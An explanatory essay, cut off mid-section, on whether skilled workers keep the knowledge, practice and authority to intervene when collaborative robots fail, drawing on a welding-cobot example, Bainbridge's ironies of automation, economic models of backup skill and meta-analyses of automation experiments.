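# Whether skilled workers can still step in when collaborative robots fail

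## What a worker must do when a collaborative robot fails

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm designed to share a workspace with people, often without a safety cage. Cobots assemble, load machines, inspect, pack, stack pallets, glue and weld. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey of the field, cites PSA and Fiat Chrysler car plants, where cobots help to fit doors and hoods. The research firm Omdia puts worldwide shipments at nearly 150,000 in 2025, according to Manufacturing Dive, a trade publication.

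Factories keep people beside collaborative robots partly so that someone can correct the robots' errors. It is harder than it looks to tell whether those workers still have the knowledge, practice, time and authority to do so, because correcting an error can mean several quite different jobs.

### The robot and the person beside it

A conventional industrial robot works behind a fence, and in most installations it stops when somebody opens the gate. A cobot uses built-in safety functions instead of a fence. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes four in its Technical Manual. The arm may stop and hold still while a person is close, slow down as the person approaches, move only while a worker guides it by hand, or limit its force so that a bump doesn't injure anyone.

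The tool on the end of the arm can still be dangerous. For *When Is a Robot a Cobot?*, Guertler, Tomidei and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 people who make, sell, install, study or use cobots in Australia, and found a common belief that a cobot is safe whatever it is doing. Although factories still say "cobot", the 2025 revision of the international safety standard goes against that belief by dropping the term "collaborative robot" and calling only the application collaborative, as Packaging News' *What's in a name?* reports.

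The operator is the worker who runs, watches or works beside the robot. The two rarely seem to work on the same part at once. The nine manufacturing experts interviewed for *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020) described mostly simple contact, such as pressing start and stop. Most of Guertler's interviewees did not use their cobots for truly collaborative work either. A typical operator loads parts, starts the cycle, does some other job while it runs and then takes the finished pieces away.

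Robot cells differ in how much of a task the machine performs, from gathering information to acting on it. Researchers call this the degree of automation. A welding cobot that repeats a stored path takes over the action from the operator. If it also has a camera that finds the joint, it takes over some of the information gathering.

### Four kinds of failure

The easiest failure to recognise is a stop, when the arm drops a part or a sensor trips and production halts. Workers don't have to be especially alert to notice it, but someone still has to work out why it happened.

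A robot can also keep running but make defective parts. Every cycle finishes on time and no alarm sounds, so a worker can detect the failure only by checking the parts.

A collaborative robot can also make wrong or unsafe movements. OSHA lists causes including control faults, electrical interference, and one program calling another that runs at a different speed. It adds that complex programs contain some movements so rare that workers do not expect them. The operator may have a second or two to react, and the right response is usually to hit the stop or get out of the way. Such a movement is the clearest example of an automation surprise, in which an automated system does something its operator did not expect or cannot explain.

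Finally, the program may no longer fit the parts. If a supplier changes a dimension or a new batch arrives slightly bent, the robot still does exactly what it was taught. Somebody must then change the program, the parts or the fixture that holds them, and the fault may lie outside the operator's department.

These kinds overlap. A program that no longer fits the parts often leads to defective products, and sometimes to a collision followed by a stop.

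### A welding cobot that drifts

In a small shop that makes steel brackets, for example, the operator clamps the pieces into a fixture and presses start, the cobot welds six short seams, and the operator unloads the bracket. Someone taught the cobot its path months ago by moving the torch to a series of points and storing them. The arm has good repeatability, meaning that it returns consistently to a programmed position. Even so, over two weeks the seams drift to one side of the joint.

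An intervention is any human action that prevents, stops, corrects or makes up for a robot failure. Itadera and Domae (2023), in *Motion Priority Optimization Framework toward Automated and Teleoperated Robot Cooperation*, take a sequence from the international robot safety standard: stop the cell, enter it, recover the system, leave, and restart. This sequence works for their example, a dropped part. With a drifting seam, two steps have to come before it, and most of the difficulty is there, because nobody stops a cell that appears to be working.

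The operator has to notice the fault by looking at the seams, and has to know what a good one looks like. This is part of situation awareness, which is knowing what the system is doing, what that means and what it will do next. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* (Wolffgramm, Corporaal and Groen, 2025) applies to cobot work an older scheme that sorts errors by which of these three kinds of knowledge fails. The operator may not see a displaced seam because it is on the underside, may see it but take it for ordinary variation, or may know that it is off but not realise that it will miss the joint within days.

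Complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, makes all of this worse. Checking one bracket in fifty may be sensible when the arm has never missed, but it is too little once the clamps begin to wear, and the operator has no obvious signal that this has happened. At one bracket every two minutes, a fault that nobody notices for an eight-hour shift spoils 240 brackets.

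The worker must identify which of several faults has pushed a seam sideways, and the pattern of the errors helps to tell them apart. If the fixture has shifted along the table, all six seams are off in the same direction on the bracket. If a knock has bent the torch's neck, seams welded with the torch turned differently are off in different directions. If a new batch of steel has a different edge, only the seams along that edge are off, and the errors start on the day the batch arrived. Heat can also pull the pieces out of place during welding, which a welder is more likely to think of than a robot technician.

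The arm may also be wearing out. OSHA notes that robot programs do not account for the cumulative failure of mechanical parts. Nguyen and Marvel (2022), in *Evaluation of Robot Degradation on Human-Robot Collaborative Performance in Manufacturing*, studied a related case, an arm that pushes pegs into holes while its joint-angle and current sensors degrade. When the arm pushed straight in, it was fast but sensitive to the degradation, and a person had to insert more pegs by hand. When it searched for the hole first, it was slower but less affected. How much a worker must do by hand therefore depends partly on the robot's program, which the worker may have had no say in.

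The worker must make the cell safe, because a cobot that has stopped moving may still be on. In one safety mode, the motors stay powered and the arm may restart by itself once the sensors detect nobody nearby. OSHA describes an accident, involving a robot of unstated type, in which a service worker cleaned a dirty sensor reflector while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could continue, and the arm struck the worker.

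The bracket operator therefore has to know which state to put the machine in. To replace a torch, the worker cuts the power and locks it off. Correcting a path requires power, so the worker switches to manual mode, which limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second, and keeps a three-position switch half-pressed. Letting go of the switch or squeezing it hard stops the arm. The worker must also guard against the hot torch and the arc, because limits on the arm's force don't protect against either.

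The worker either corrects the program or welds by hand. Corrections are made with a teach pendant, a portable control unit. If the torch is bent, the worker straightens or replaces it and then redefines the tool centre point, which is the point the controller treats as the working tip. If the fixture has moved, the worker moves it back or shifts the whole program to match.

Adjusting each stored point until the seams look right is a tempting mistake. It works at first, but if the cause was a bent torch, every seam will be off in the other direction once someone fits a straight one.

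The alternative is to set the cobot aside and weld the brackets by hand. This requires a free welding set, room to reach the joint, and a worker who still has the skill. Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does the task by hand after the automation fails or is removed.

To restart the robot, the worker clears the half-finished bracket, makes sure the program will begin at the right place, and runs a test piece. The worker then inspects the piece, perhaps by cutting it open, since a seam can look sound even if it missed the root of the joint. Somebody also has to find the brackets from the past two weeks and decide which ones to hold back.

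### Skill, robot knowledge, and room to act

Corrective capacity is the awareness, knowledge, manual skill, time, access and authority a worker needs to intervene successfully. The question of whether skilled workers can still step in combines three separate issues.

The first requirement is skill in the original task. A master welder judges the molten pool by its shape and the arc by its sound, and adjusts without stopping to think. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which a worker gains through experience and can use but not fully put into words. Deskilling is the loss of a skill that a worker once had because the work no longer exercises it, and people who worry about it usually have skill in the original task in mind. Someone who joined the shop after the cobot and never learned to weld has not been deskilled, but can't take over the welding when the cobot fails either.

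The worker also needs to understand the robot, which welding does not teach. A person can spend thirty years welding without learning what a tool centre point is, or that a motionless arm may still be live. The experts in *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* thought that anything beyond simple contact with a cobot required traditional robotics skills, despite the promise of easy programming.

A worker who has both may still not be free to act. OSHA's manual assigns troubleshooting, program touch-up and recalibration to maintenance and repair workers, and treats the operator mainly as someone to protect while the machine runs. It also lists pressure to resume production as a reason workers skip steps. Wolffgramm and colleagues distinguish several levels of authority over a cobot: permission to pause and resume the arm, to change its speed, to reassign tasks between person and robot, and to alter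 the program. An operator who can only pause and resume the arm can stop the bad brackets, but can't correct the path without permission to alter the program.

A master welder may be the first to notice that a cobot is drifting off its path, and may be able to weld the bracket well by hand, but still be unable to restart the cobot because they lack the training or the password. Technicians, meanwhile, sometimes correct the path without noticing that the new weld is getting too little heat.

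*Robots as a Place for Socializing* (Cheon, Schneiders and colleagues, 2022) describes something close to the first case at a Danish factory, which the researchers visited for three months. The company had just replaced a fully manual assembly line with a cell containing two cobots. The six operators they interviewed had no formal training on the cobots and learned from errors as they came up. The day shift could ask outside technicians for help, but the evening and night shifts had no technicians on site. One evening or night operator described arriving to find that the robot had reported an error nobody had taught her to deal with. Another recalled that when the cobot was running badly, the shift ran production by hand.

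The workers still had the manual skill, but their knowledge of the robot and access to help were patchy. Their manual skill doesn't show much about whether such skill lasts, since the line had been manual until shortly before. In five years, workers there might no longer be able to do the job by hand. That worry goes back at least to 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation removes the practice people need for when it fails.

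The out-of-the-loop problem occurs when people respond more slowly or less well to a failure because automation has been doing the work. It can affect a worker whose skills are intact but who has lost track of what the machine was doing. A poor response to a failure is therefore weak evidence of deskilling, and a researcher who wants to show deskilling has to test the hand skill separately.

### What a direct test would look like

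To test whether welders can still step in when a cobot fails, a researcher could have qualified welders make test pieces before the cobot arrives. Inspectors would score the pieces without knowing who made them. Without this baseline, the researcher couldn't tell whether a welder had lost a skill or never had it. Some of the welders would then work beside a cobot for a year or more, while a comparable group continued to weld by hand.

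The researcher would make the seams drift without warning in the welders' own cell, during an ordinary shift with its ordinary quota. The researcher would then measure each step of the intervention: how many bad brackets went by before anyone noticed, whether the diagnosis was right, whether the worker made the cell safe, how good the corrected or hand-welded seams were, and how long the restart took. Other trials would test the three ingredients separately. Each welder would weld at a bench with no robot present, and diagnose a faulty cobot with no time limit. Some welders would get full permission to change the program and others would not.

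Such a study is hard to arrange because it takes years, spoils product, and requires a factory to let researchers cause failures on purpose.

The closest laboratory test is still far from the real task. Klein, Huch and colleagues (2024), in *Creating a Framework for a User-Friendly Cobot Failure Management in Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 35 apprentices at the robot maker KUKA bolt brackets to a panel while a cobot held the nuts on the far side. The researchers did not tell them that the arm would fail. In one session it let go of a nut too early, and in another it lined up badly with the hole, a fault similar to a drifting seam. A tablet beside the panel offered step-by-step help, but 78.6% of the apprentices did not use it to fix the fault until a researcher pointed it out. After that, everyone completed the repair, and at the second failure everyone went straight to the tablet.

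The study used a real cobot with unannounced faults, and the participants had some trade training. But they were apprentices with no long experience to lose, they had first encountered the robot only minutes before, and the cobot corrected its misaligned arm by recalibrating itself. The result is some evidence about whether people find help when they first meet a failure, but not about whether skilled workers keep their abilities after years of working beside a robot.

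Other kinds of evidence have different gaps. Simulator studies of airline pilots can surprise experts who have years of exposure, but they don't involve collaborative robots. Student experiments, such as the one Wolffgramm and colleagues ran with 40 participants, use these robots but don't test skilled workers. Interviews like those in Denmark reach real operators in their own cell, but nobody timed a response or scored a part. Accident records contain real failures with real consequences, but they are skewed because people seldom record a fault that an operator fixed in two minutes.

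## Theories of how automation affects the skill to intervene

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) based her warning about lost practice mainly on process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. An automatic controller ran the plant, and an operator had to take over when something went wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody planned as a job.

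### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that operators lose manual skill when they don't use it, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when. Experienced operators can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with few adjustments, whereas inexperienced operators repeatedly overshoot and correct. An operator who has spent years watching the controller may therefore take over as a beginner. Such an operator has to wait to see what each adjustment does, and then can't easily tell whether an odd result comes from the fault or from their own mistake.

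The studies she cites here compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones. She cites none that followed the same people through years of disuse, so at this point she is assuming, reasonably, that skill fades.

Diagnosis has a similar problem. People retrieve knowledge easily if they use it often, and they build diagnostic knowledge only by using it and finding out whether it worked. Classroom teaching without practical exercises doesn't replace that. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. In the bracket shop, the welder who handed the seams to the cobot can probably still tell a shifted fixture from a bent torch, but a successor who has only loaded parts may not know where to start.

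Operators also need to know the current state of the process, which takes time to learn. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly has only minimal information. In the bracket shop, an operator might need to know that somebody replaced the clamps on Tuesday and that a new batch of steel arrived yesterday.

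Operators who are asked only to watch and call for help can't keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm therefore has to detect faults, and somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a fixture is slipping, a cobot with a camera that follows the joint could correct a little more each day until it reaches the end of its range.

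Operators take over when something is already wrong, and they may need to take unusual actions. They should therefore be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation tends to leave them less skilled, and the failure gives them more to do.

Parts of this argument fit a cobot cell badly. Bainbridge herself recommended automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap, and stopping a cobot usually is. Müller and Oehm (2018), in *Process industries versus discrete processing*, reviewed the literature on how such differences affect operators. In a process plant, feedback comes late, people in the control room see the process only through instruments, and nobody can pause a chemical reaction. On lines that make and pack separate items, operators can see most faults directly, get immediate feedback, and can stop the machine. A cobot cell is much more like the packing line. (Müller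 and Oehm rate the role of safety on such lines as negligible, which nobody should assume of an arm that moves beside people.)

A welder whose cobot has stopped can take an hour to find out what happened, so not knowing its current state matters less than it would in a process plant. Faded manual skill and lack of practice at diagnosis matter just as much as they would there. So does the difficulty of monitoring, because the cobot doesn't stop when a seam drifts.

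### What later accidents add

In 2017 Strauch, a retired US transport accident investigator, assessed how well Bainbridge's argument had held up. *Ironies of Automation*, which borrows Bainbridge's title, reviews accidents on ships, aircraft and a pipeline. The accident that most closely matches the argument happened on a cruise ship, after the captain and staff captain entered unsuitable settings into the navigation system and left the bridge. The second mate saw the ship's turns growing, switched the system off and steered by hand. His corrections made the turns larger, the ship heeled to 24 degrees, and 298 of the 4,454 people on board were injured.

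Strauch treats this accident as an almost exact case of the overshooting that Bainbridge predicted. However, the mate didn't know about the settings, and there is no earlier measure of his steering to compare with. The accident is therefore decent evidence that people act badly when they take over without knowing the system's current state, but weak evidence that his steering skill had declined.

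Another of his cases suggests an explanation that Bainbridge did not consider, which is that automation can hide a weakness the operator already had. The captain of a small airliner that crashed near Columbus, Ohio, in 1994 had failed two qualifying flight tests before passing each on a second attempt. According to a colleague, he usually let the autopilot fly instrument approaches. On the accident flight, the autopilot held the correct path, but the airspeed, which he had to control himself, fell too low. He had this weakness before he used the autopilot, which had only concealed it. Similarly, someone who never welded well could get by for years while a cobot welds the seams, and when the cobot fails, that lack of skill would look the same as deskilling.

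Strauch writes that nobody yet knows how operators can get the full benefit of automation while staying vigilant and keeping their manual and diagnostic skills, or how best to display information so that an operator can find the cause of several simultaneous alarms. He also says that training falls behind as designers add functions. He doubts that the ironies of automation can be resolved while every system can have unforeseen faults, because people will still have to be ready to step in.

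Strauch concedes that accidents have become rarer. The United States had two or three major airline accidents a year around 1983, whereas the latest fatal ones he could name were in 2009 and 2013. He credits more reliable equipment and better procedures, oversight and training. This doesn't refute Bainbridge, who never claimed that automation increases the total number of accidents. Crews can become worse at recovering from failures even as overall safety improves. Strauch's method can't show how often this happens, because he picked cases in which recovery had failed and had no count of successful recoveries.

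### Skill that grows beside the machine

German sociologists of work who studied skilled workers at automatic machines emphasized something different. Böhle's *Relevance of Experience-based Work in Modern Processes* draws on interviews with engineers, managers, foremen and workers, some of them in firms that used computer-controlled machine tools. The interviewees repeatedly said that metal varies and no program anticipates everything, so someone has to adjust the program to the material on the machine.

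Böhle distinguishes two ways of working. In "objectifying" action, a worker relies on measurements and theory, sets feelings aside, and plans before acting. In "subjectifying" action, the worker perceives with several senses at once and compares the present situation with remembered ones, including their sounds and smells. The worker plans while acting, because each step depends on how the machine responded to the last. One worker explained that he could feel by hand whether a workpiece sat properly and used the gauge only to confirm it. Others could sense trouble before any clear sign appeared.

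In Böhle's theory, tacit knowledge is both a stock of past experience and a way of gaining new experience, which workers keep using as long as they are in contact with the process. Others in the same tradition go further and argue that complex automation increases the need for such knowledge, since the machine takes over the predictable work and a small disturbance can spread through a tightly linked production line. Each awkward batch or change of product also gives workers a new chance to learn. Later interviews in assembly plants give this some support.

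Böhle found that firms expected workers to use their senses but also made this harder. Casings hid the cutting tool, machines ran faster, and managers moved people between machines so that nobody had a regular machine any more. Some workers removed the safety covers to see what was going on.

Böhle and Bainbridge agree that a factory can still need a skill after it has removed workers' means of maintaining it, but they differ over what counts as practice. For Bainbridge, practice is mainly controlling the process oneself. Böhle holds that workers also learn by listening to, touching and adjusting a process that the machine controls. On his view, a cobot without a cage should help because the worker can stand close to it, but an operator who loads the fixture and leaves for another job benefits little.

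The sociological evidence is weak in that it comes from interviews, which show only what people believe about their skill. Böhle did not test whether workers with a "feel" for the machine found faults sooner than others. Skilled workers benefit from being thought irreplaceable, but the owner of a machine-building firm, who might have saved money by hiring lower-paid workers, told Böhle much the same as they did.

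### Daily failures and yearly failures

Bainbridge wrote that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it, while the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. If this also holds for cobots, a worker whose cobot fails every day should stay alert and practised, while one whose cobot fails once a year should be worse at noticing, diagnosing and correcting failures unless the factory pays for practice.

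Böhle's theory predicts the same outcome as Bainbridge's for a robot that fails daily. If the robot fails only once a year, Böhle's theory implies that the worker's ability to step in depends on what they do between failures. Someone who sets up the cell, adjusts it for each batch and checks the seams by eye and ear may stay good at sensing trouble, and their work may even be why the robot fails so rarely. Someone who only loads parts should do as badly as Bainbridge would expect.

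A factory could test this by comparing setters and loaders who work beside equally reliable robots. If Böhle is right, the setters should be much better at noticing and diagnosing faults. That result would also fit Bainbridge's theory, since she linked diagnostic knowledge to its use. Neither theory gives much reason to expect the setters to still weld well by hand, because adjusting a cobot doesn't give them practice controlling the molten pool.

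Dealing with failures every day doesn't guarantee that operators can diagnose them well, either. Müller and Oehm describe a yoghurt plant where trays of cups kept falling off a conveyor belt. The operators stopped the machines, cleaned up and restarted, and seven minutes later it happened again. They got a lot of practice at clearing trays but none at finding the cause. Dust from the cardboard had made the belt slippery, so the trays turned about 85 degrees instead of 90 and tipped over at the next section. At the shift change, an operator who knew the problem wiped the belt with a wet sponge, and no tray fell for the rest of the shift.

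This fits Bainbridge's condition that people need feedback about whether their knowledge works. An operator whose cobot drops a part every morning could likewise learn to press reset. The experience is also specific to the fault, so repeatedly clearing dropped nuts does not teach an operator to recognise a drifting weld.

### When a firm pays for backup skill

Bainbridge and Böhle treat changes in skill mostly as something that happens to workers, but employers also choose how much skill to preserve. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) built an economic model of that choice in *Managing the Human Fallback*. They had AI systems in mind, in fields such as software and radiology, but the model's structure fits any machine that usually outperforms the worker beside it.

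The model has two periods. The worker's skill $s$ and the machine's capability $\alpha$ are both measured as the share of tasks done correctly. The machine fails with probability $\pi$, and the worker then does the job alone. The firm chooses engagement $h$, from 0 to 1, which is how much of the work it sends through the worker when the machine is running. With $\lambda$ tasks per period and revenue $R$ for each correct one, expected revenue is

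$$\lambda R\left[(1-\pi)\bigl(\alpha+\delta h(s-\alpha)\bigr)+\pi s\right],$$

where $\delta$ is how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. If the worker is less good than the machine, involving them costs output today. The reason to do it anyway is the effect on next period's skill:

$$s_{\text{next}}=s+(1-\pi)\left[h(\phi\pi+\gamma)-\gamma\right](\alpha-s).$$

Here $\phi$ is the rate of learning and $\gamma$ the rate of erosion. Learning is fastest when the machine works some of the time and fails some of the time, since the worker is assumed to learn both from seeing it work and from standing in for it. Skill stays constant when $h=\gamma/(\phi\pi+\gamma)$. With $\phi=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.3$, taken from one of the paper's illustrations, a machine that fails 45% of the time requires engagement of 0.57 to keep the worker's skill constant. At a 5% failure rate, it requires 0.92.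 Skill is therefore harder to maintain when the machine is more reliable, as Bainbridge argued.

If workers can't leave, a firm invests in backup skill when the extra revenue it expects from a better stand-in exceeds the output lost today plus the higher wage it must pay later. It aims for a target level of skill and involves the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to gain and bringing them up to the target costs little. It lets the skills of workers already above the target decline. As future failures become less likely, the target falls. With the other values in the same illustration, the firm stops building backup skill once the later failure probability drops below about 10%. That figure is only illustrative, but a cobot that is out of action for one day a year has a failure probability far below it.

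Which workers a firm invests in can change when workers are able to take their skill elsewhere. Singh and colleagues add a second, identical firm that pays the same wages, so workers choose between the two partly by how much skill each job will build. Involving workers then helps a firm attract them as well as build their skill. Among workers still below the machine's level, firms have more reason to attract the more skilled this way, because an extra unit of skill adds more to their future wages and involving them reduces output less. Firms can therefore switch from investing in the weakest workers to investing in the strongest.

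Whether total investment rises depends on how much workers care about such differences. If they respond weakly, the firm gains few recruits and still loses skill it paid for. In the cases that could be solved, it then usually invests less than the firm with captive workers, and never more. If they respond strongly, it may invest more. Two identical firms can also end up with different strategies, where one trains workers and the other hires them away. In one numerical example, the firm that hires them away earns 7.732 per worker and the firm that trains them earns 7.465.

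In a welding shop, this applies most to welding skill, which any competitor would pay for. Knowledge of one cell's quirks is worth little elsewhere, so a firm can invest in it with less fear of losing the investment.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to skilled workers. It holds constant the skill of anyone who is already as good as the machine, so in the model a master welder who outperforms the cobot never gets worse from disuse, even though this is the kind of worker Bainbridge worried about. The model also counts a failure only as lost output and leaves out injuries, broken equipment and recalled products.

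### When the machine also does the checking

In that model, a firm with captive workers changes its spending on backup skill when the machine becomes more reliable, but not when it becomes more capable. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, reach a different result because they model people who look for errors alongside an automated checker. Human skill adds value even while the checker works, but under the conditions they assume, it adds less as the checker improves, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs keeps less of it. This would apply to the bracket shop if it installed a camera to inspect every seam.

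In one simulation, an organisation with a mediocre checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first goes down. An organisation with an excellent checker catches 99.3% while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first goes down, because the organisation has stopped all routine practice. Retraining begins at once, and after ten periods the gap between the two organisations has narrowed to about 6 percentage points.

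Singh and colleagues examine how much skill a firm would choose to keep, while Gan and Gan also ask how much it would need to meet a set standard until new training takes effect. If 10% of skill disappears each period and retraining takes four periods to help, an organisation must start with 1.37 times the skill it requires to avoid falling short in the meantime. A firm that sends operators on a welding course only after the cobot breaks down still needs enough welding skill for the weeks before they finish.

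All of these numbers come from assumed parameters. The simulation also assumes that errors are equally common whether or not the checker works, which may be too favourable to the organisation. For example, a batch of steel with an unusual edge could disrupt the camera's readings and shift the seams on the same day.

### Fewer failures, worse recovery

A factory isn't necessarily worse off when its workers lose skill, as an invented example shows. Multiplying the three chances below gives the chance of recovery, provided each one assumes that the previous step succeeded.

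| Invented figures | Unreliable robot | Reliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Chance of diagnosing | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance of correcting | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Chance of recovery | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Failures per year | 250 | 5 |
| Unrecovered failures per year | about 88 | about 3 |

The worker beside the reliable robot is about half as likely to recover from a given failure. No single step of the recovery got much worse, but the losses at each step multiply. The factory still has 85 fewer unrecovered failures a year because so few failures occur. Strauch's accident numbers could likewise be falling even as people become less able to recover from a given failure.

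The reliable robot becomes the more expensive one if its rare failures cost enough. Suppose each unrecovered failure of the unreliable robot costs $100 in scrap and delay, or about $8,800 a year. If each unrecovered failure of the reliable robot costs $5,000, the yearly total is about $16,600. The two totals are equal when an unrecovered failure of the reliable robot costs roughly 27 times as much as one of the unreliable robot.

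Such a ratio is plausible. Engineers tend to remove the faults they understand, so those that remain may be the unusual ones. A fault that nobody notices for a whole shift spoils far more brackets than one caught after ten minutes, and a shop that trusts its robot may have sold its spare welding set. But a better robot might do less damage when it fails, for instance by stopping as soon as a seam moves out of tolerance. The number of failures alone isn't enough to tell whether each failure has become more or less harmful.

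To decide whether practice is worth paying for, the factory should compare the reliable robot with and without a practised worker, rather than compare the two robots. If the worker had kept the old 0.65 chance of recovery, five failures a year would leave about 1.8 unrecovered instead of 3.3. At $5,000 per unrecovered failure, the lost skill costs about $7,800 a year, which would pay for a fair amount of practice at bench welding. At $100 per failure, it costs $156 a year, which is too little to justify maintaining the skill.

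Averages of this kind are a poor guide when the failure can injure someone. Gan and Gan distinguish minimising expected loss from meeting a minimum standard whenever a failure occurs, because the two goals can require different amounts of skill. If the factory required workers to recover from at least 60% of dangerous failures, the worker beside the unreliable robot would meet the requirement and the worker beside the reliable one would not, even if the reliable robot failed only once in ten years.

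## Experiments on taking over from failed automation

Bainbridge's argument implies that people recover worse from a failure when the machine has been doing more of the work. Researchers can test part of this in an afternoon. They give people a simulated job with different amounts of automation, let the automation work properly for a while, then make it fail without warning and compare how well people cope.

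### What the experiments measure

These experiments usually vary how much the automation does. One participant might run a simulated plant by hand, another might get advice from a program, and another might only watch while the program runs the plant. All of them then face the same failure. The researchers time how long each person takes to notice it and to regain control, and they score how well each person runs the plant by hand after the failure.

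Researchers often measure situation awareness too. A common technique is to freeze the simulation and ask participants what was happening, for example whether a valve was open or closed. Some instead infer awareness from mistakes, such as following the automation's wrong advice or missing a problem that it failed to flag.

When automation shuts down completely, everyone notices, so experiments with this kind of failure test only how well people take over. When it keeps running but gives wrong advice, people also have to realise that something is wrong. A cobot that stops in mid-cycle is like a complete shutdown, but one whose seams drift is more like a program that gives wrong advice, so the most relevant evidence for drift is whether people catch the error at all.

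### An expert system that stopped working

In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. Participants had different degrees of control over those decisions, and they had to decide on their own when the system failed. Those who had used more automation took longer to decide, and slow decision-making was associated with low situation awareness. Participants who had kept more control lost less situation awareness.

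Participants might have stopped checking because they trusted the program, or might have got less feedback from the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had been taking in information passively instead of using it to make decisions. In the bracket shop, an operator who watches a machine choose the heat for each batch doesn't have to look closely at the metal, as a welder making that choice would.

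This explanation is more plausible because participants had no second task to distract them, and those with more automation did not report a significantly different workload. But the researchers measured awareness rather than controlling it, so something else about watching a machine could have caused both the low awareness and the slow decisions.

A later experiment had different results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared several levels of automation in a control task with changing conditions. With more automation, participants tended to have higher situation awareness and to report a higher workload. The level of automation had almost no relation to how well they worked by hand after a failure.

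### Pooling 18 experiments

Single experiments are small, and they disagree. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a 2014 meta-analysis in which three of them and another colleague pooled 18 experiments. It tested what they call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation (DOA) should improve performance and reduce workload while the automation works, but leave people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when it fails.

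The researchers searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards and asked colleagues for technical reports. A study qualified if it compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure.

To rank the degrees, they divided work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Medical equipment, for instance, could flag an abnormal symptom, suggest a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver a drug through a pump. Other things being equal, automation has a higher degree if it takes on later stages, covers more stages, or does more within a stage. These rules can't rank a machine that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a late stage.

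Few of the studies reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rank orders. For each study they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by performance, and they treated conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which in the simplest case, without ties, is

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

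Here $n$ is the number of conditions, $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. If performance gets worse with every step up in automation, $\tau$ is −1. The overall result is the average over the studies.

| Measure | Studies | Average τ | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
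| Manual performance after a breakdown | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

The evidence that automation helps while it works is much stronger than the evidence that it harms recovery. In five of the nine studies, people who had worked with more automation performed worse manually after a breakdown. Three studies found essentially no relation, and one found the opposite. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double the p-values, to about 0.06 for manual performance and 0.10 for awareness, and neither would meet the usual 0.05 threshold.

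Tau also measures only how consistent an effect is. Extra delays of half a second and ten minutes would both give −1 if the delay grew with every step. A factory manager could not use these numbers to estimate how many bad brackets to expect.

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but they had very little to compare. Only one of the nine studies of manual performance after a breakdown seems to have tested professionals, who were air traffic controllers, and it found no effect of the degree of automation. Cobot operators have usually seen their robot fail many times, but none of the 18 experiments let participants experience failures during training. Other research has found that such experience changes how people use automation.

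### Where the harm may grow

The researchers proposed that the harm grows sharply when automation moves from analysing information to choosing what to do. In the six studies that compared systems on either side of this boundary, the average τ was +0.68 for performance while the automation worked and −0.90 for manual performance after a breakdown.

The figures for the individual studies indicate that the −0.90, though large, is the average of just two experiments, and two of the meta-analysis's authors worked on both. The other four don't seem to have measured manual performance after a breakdown. The result may still be right, but it needs independent repetition before anyone uses it to design a factory.

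If Endsley and Kiris were right about passive processing, it could explain such a boundary. People who still choose the action would have to keep thinking about the situation, even if a machine gathers and analyses the information for them, while people who only watch a machine choose would have less reason to do so.

Most cobots are past the boundary, because the operator chooses very little while they run. Endsley and Kiris's results had suggested that medium degrees of automation might be best, but the meta-analysis found no evidence of a level that brings the benefits without the drawbacks. For designers worried about recovery, it recommends keeping people involved in both choosing and carrying out actions. In the bracket shop, the operator could choose the settings for each batch and weld the first bracket by hand.

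### Licensed operators and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with crews of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which models a whole plant and its control room. They had argued in an earlier exchange that simple and complex systems differ in kind. If so, an effect found in students doing a simple task may not hold for a crew running a reactor.

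The automation was a computerised system that helped crews carry out test procedures. Crews used it at three degrees of automation and also worked without it. In each session, a crew first spent about 30 minutes testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves and checking that each relief valve had closed. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close a separate block valve to compensate.

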